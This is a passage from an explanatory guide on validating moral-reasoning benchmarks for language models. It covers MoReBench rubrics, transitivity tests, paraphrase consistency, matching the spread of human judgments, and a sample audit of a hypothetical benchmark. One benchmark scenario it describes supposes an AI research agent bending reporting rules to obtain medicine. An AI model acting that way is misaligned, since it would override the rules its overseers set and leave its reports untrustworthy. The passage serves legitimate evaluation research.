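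remaining correlation = (r − c²) ÷ (1 − c²)

Here r is the correlation between score and conduct, and c is the correlation of each with capability. If r is 0.60 and c is 0.75, the correlation that remains after controlling for capability is only 0.09, so capability accounts for most of the original correlation.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran this kind of test on common-sense benchmarks, using eight other tasks that involve things like sarcasm, false beliefs and indirect requests. The benchmarks predicted performance on those tasks unevenly. Reworked versions of flawed benchmarks ranked models much as the originals had, and didn't predict performance on the other tasks substantially better. Fixing the flaws in a moral benchmark may likewise not make it more useful, so builders still need to run this test even if the earlier steps went well.

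The number of models tested limits how weak a correlation a benchmark builder can detect. With 20 models, a builder has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.6 or stronger. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 models. Several versions of one model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Most builders will be able to find or rule out a strong correlation, but not measure a weak one.

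### Scoring reasons against a rubric

Some researchers score a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. For *MoReBench*, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

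Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100. If the weights are +3, +2, +1 and −3, a response that misses only the +2 earns 7 of 9 points, including 3 for avoiding the negative criterion, and scores 78.

The builders checked that the rubrics don't favor one conclusion over another. For 30 cases, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite answers, and the two sets of arguments received almost equal average scores (0.53 and 0.55). The scores of weaker arguments differed significantly from those of strong ones. Benchmarks that score verdicts usually lack this kind of evidence.

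The approach also has weaknesses. More than 70% of the experts came from the United States or Britain. A model marks the responses, and in its worst category, its agreement with the experts' marks was 76 out of 100 on a standard measure (F1). Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion. A second version of the score corrects for this by multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by the average length in characters, so 60 points for 3,000 characters become 20. That seems too harsh for dilemmas in which a good answer may need several paragraphs.

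The benchmark's builders concluded from the original results that leading models' moral reasoning was lacking. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* disputes this. The philosophers had listed the considerations a good answer should include, whereas the models had written open-ended answers without seeing the list. When the critics gave models the philosophers' task of writing a rubric, the rubrics from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of what the human rubrics contained, while the same models' open-ended answers had scored 68 to 72.

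The critics also argued that many of the human-written criteria were too specific, for instance by requiring a response both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria to meet MoReBench's own requirement that they be general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first finding is good evidence that the models had more knowledge than their answers had shown. The second is harder to interpret, because rewriting a demanding criterion as a general one may remove an unfair obstacle or just make the test easier. The two models that did the rewriting gained about as much as the others, so the rewriting doesn't seem to have favoured them. But Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, ended up with 89.0, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that can't separate those two is of little use for ranking models.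 Philosophers who don't know which version is the original should decide which criteria are fairer.

The critics add that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is below or above human level unless people do the same analysis. The expert arguments from the 30 cases give a rough answer. MoReBench describes a scale from 0 to 100, on which the experts would have scored about 54, below every model in the critics' comparison. But its printed formula runs from −1 to 1, and 0.54 on that scale corresponds to 77 out of 100, just above the best model's 75. The cases and lengths differed, but neither reading suggests that the best models fall far short of experts on this kind of task.

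Rubrics do not settle whether a model can find what matters in a case by itself. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six models with philosophers and non-experts. They scored how well each identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them, connected them to reasons, reached a coherent judgement and noticed missing information. The models generally beat the non-experts on standard vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

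This suggests that models do well on tidy vignettes partly because the irrelevant details have already been removed. But the second experiment's scenarios were both new and cluttered, so either change could have affected the results. Giving models the same new stories with and without the clutter would separate the effects. The finding also concerns models from 2025 or earlier, so benchmark builders should rerun the comparison on newer models before relying on it.

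### Testing whether choices form an order

A test of reasoning does not need an answer key. A model that weighs moral wrongs against one another, and judges A worse than B and B worse than C, should also judge A worse than C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models for this property, called transitivity. The models chose the worse of two violations of values such as loyalty, fairness and care. Each model did this at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

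In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model chose more often fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 changed least, but its results still changed in three of six comparisons.

Averaging hid all this. After the researchers pooled each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have an orderly ranking, much like the one most people have. An invented example shows how that can happen:

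| Judged worse | Options in first order | Options reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B rather than C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A rather than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first column, the model's answers rank A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A, which forms a cycle. The answers in the second column form a cycle in the opposite direction. Yet the averages rank the acts A, B, C. Any benchmark that reports a model's "values" from pooled answers could likewise show a ranking that the underlying answers lack, so builders should test whether the answers form a consistent order before averaging them.

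The study read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, before any reasoning, so models that reason first may do better. Passing the transitivity test would not prove much either, because a program that always calls the longer description worse would be perfectly transitive.

### Why consistency is not validity

Consistency in general has the same limitation. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. No model was coherent in all three jobs, and success in one didn't predict success in another.

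Results like these can disqualify a score, because a verdict that changes when the scenario is paraphrased can't be based on the moral facts. But stability isn't enough to validate a score, since an agent that always waited for a human would be perfectly stable however serious the leak became. Libert and colleagues detect such agents with versions of the scenario in which everyone affected and everyone in charge favours the same option, though this works only where the right answer is obvious.

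*Consistency Is Not Validity* offers direct evidence that consistency can occur without validity. A team at Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments it rated better than its other attempts. They then gave it tests that were not part of its training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous cases that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
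| Disputes in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Posts whose framing the model accepted | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables matched with the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training halved the model's flips but did not improve its judgment. This result comes from one small model, and the changes in the last two rows are modest. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt cut flips further, to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. A builder who measured quality by flips would have chosen this version, even though it was the most easily swayed by the user's framing.

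### Matching the spread of human answers

When people disagree, a majority label discards the minority's judgements. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) kept the whole distribution of judgements in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 51,776 judgements of 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, asked each model for as many judgements as people had given, and compared the shares of human and model judgements that found the behaviour acceptable.

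The average gap between models and people was 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of several. Models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap grew to between 0.30 and 0.34 on the most divisive dilemmas, where models often kept giving one answer. Models also gave less varied reasons than people did. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of those they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Prompting models with sets of values that people had used in similar dilemmas improved the match by 64.3%.

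Some of the gap is noise. Each dilemma had about 32 judgements, so even a model that matched the population exactly would show an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly divided case. The remaining gap is large.

The human data are the weaker part. Forum users decide whom to blame in a quarrel, which differs slightly from judging whether an act is acceptable. To reduce the chance that models would recognise the posts, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. The forum users had judged the original posts, so they and the models read different texts. The remaining dilemmas may also not be typical even of Reddit.

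Matching a distribution also doesn't require moral reasoning, since a coin toss would do very well on evenly divided dilemmas. It can also conflict with other goals. On those dilemmas, a model that approves of the act half the time would score well by this measure but badly by that of Libert and colleagues, who treat such indecision as a fault. The right measure depends on the claim from step 1. Someone simulating public opinion needs the spread of answers, but a randomly chosen citizen's verdict doesn't help a user who asks for advice.

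### A sample audit

The Push Scale is a hypothetical benchmark with 24 pairs of stories. In each pair, someone sacrifices one person to save several, using personal force in one version and operating a device in the other. A hundred American adults judged each version. A model earns a point for each pair in which it approves of the personal-force version less often than the device version. The makers tested ten models and say that a high score shows "humanity's aversion to violence" and predicts safe behaviour in robots.

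| Step | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The makers claim a universal human aversion and safe conduct, and name no result that would count against either | Narrow |
| 2. Effect | The effect of personal force replicated in all three clusters of the 45-country study | Pass |
| 3. Human answers | All participants were American; 100 per version is enough for the average but not for each pair | Narrow to American adults |
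| 4. Stories | Force lowers people's approval by 11 points on average (95% interval 6 to 16), but only in 20 of the 24 pairs | Pass, with a new scoring rule |
| 5. Formats | Seven of the ten models show the effect in all five formats | Pass for those seven |
| 6. Vanishing cases | With cars in place of victims, force changes people's approval by 1 point; two of the seven models still object to the shove | Pass for the other five |
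| 7. Conduct | The score correlates at 0.55 with restraint in a robot simulation, but at 0.10 after allowing for capability (95% interval −0.60 to 0.72) | Drop the claim about robots |

The scoring rule needs to change because a model can earn all 24 points only by differing from people on four pairs. Scoring the direction of the average effect would fix this without any new data. The conduct result comes from only ten models, too few to rule out that the score predicts behaviour, but the makers can't claim that it does without evidence of a link.

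The audit's decision is to narrow the claim to something like "on 24 pairs of stories, five of the ten models were less approving of a sacrifice when it required personal force, as American adults were, and the difference appeared in every question format." The decision would have been "drop" if people had shown no effect on these stories, or if every model had objected just as much to shoving a car. It would have been "pass" if the makers had claimed only what they had tested.
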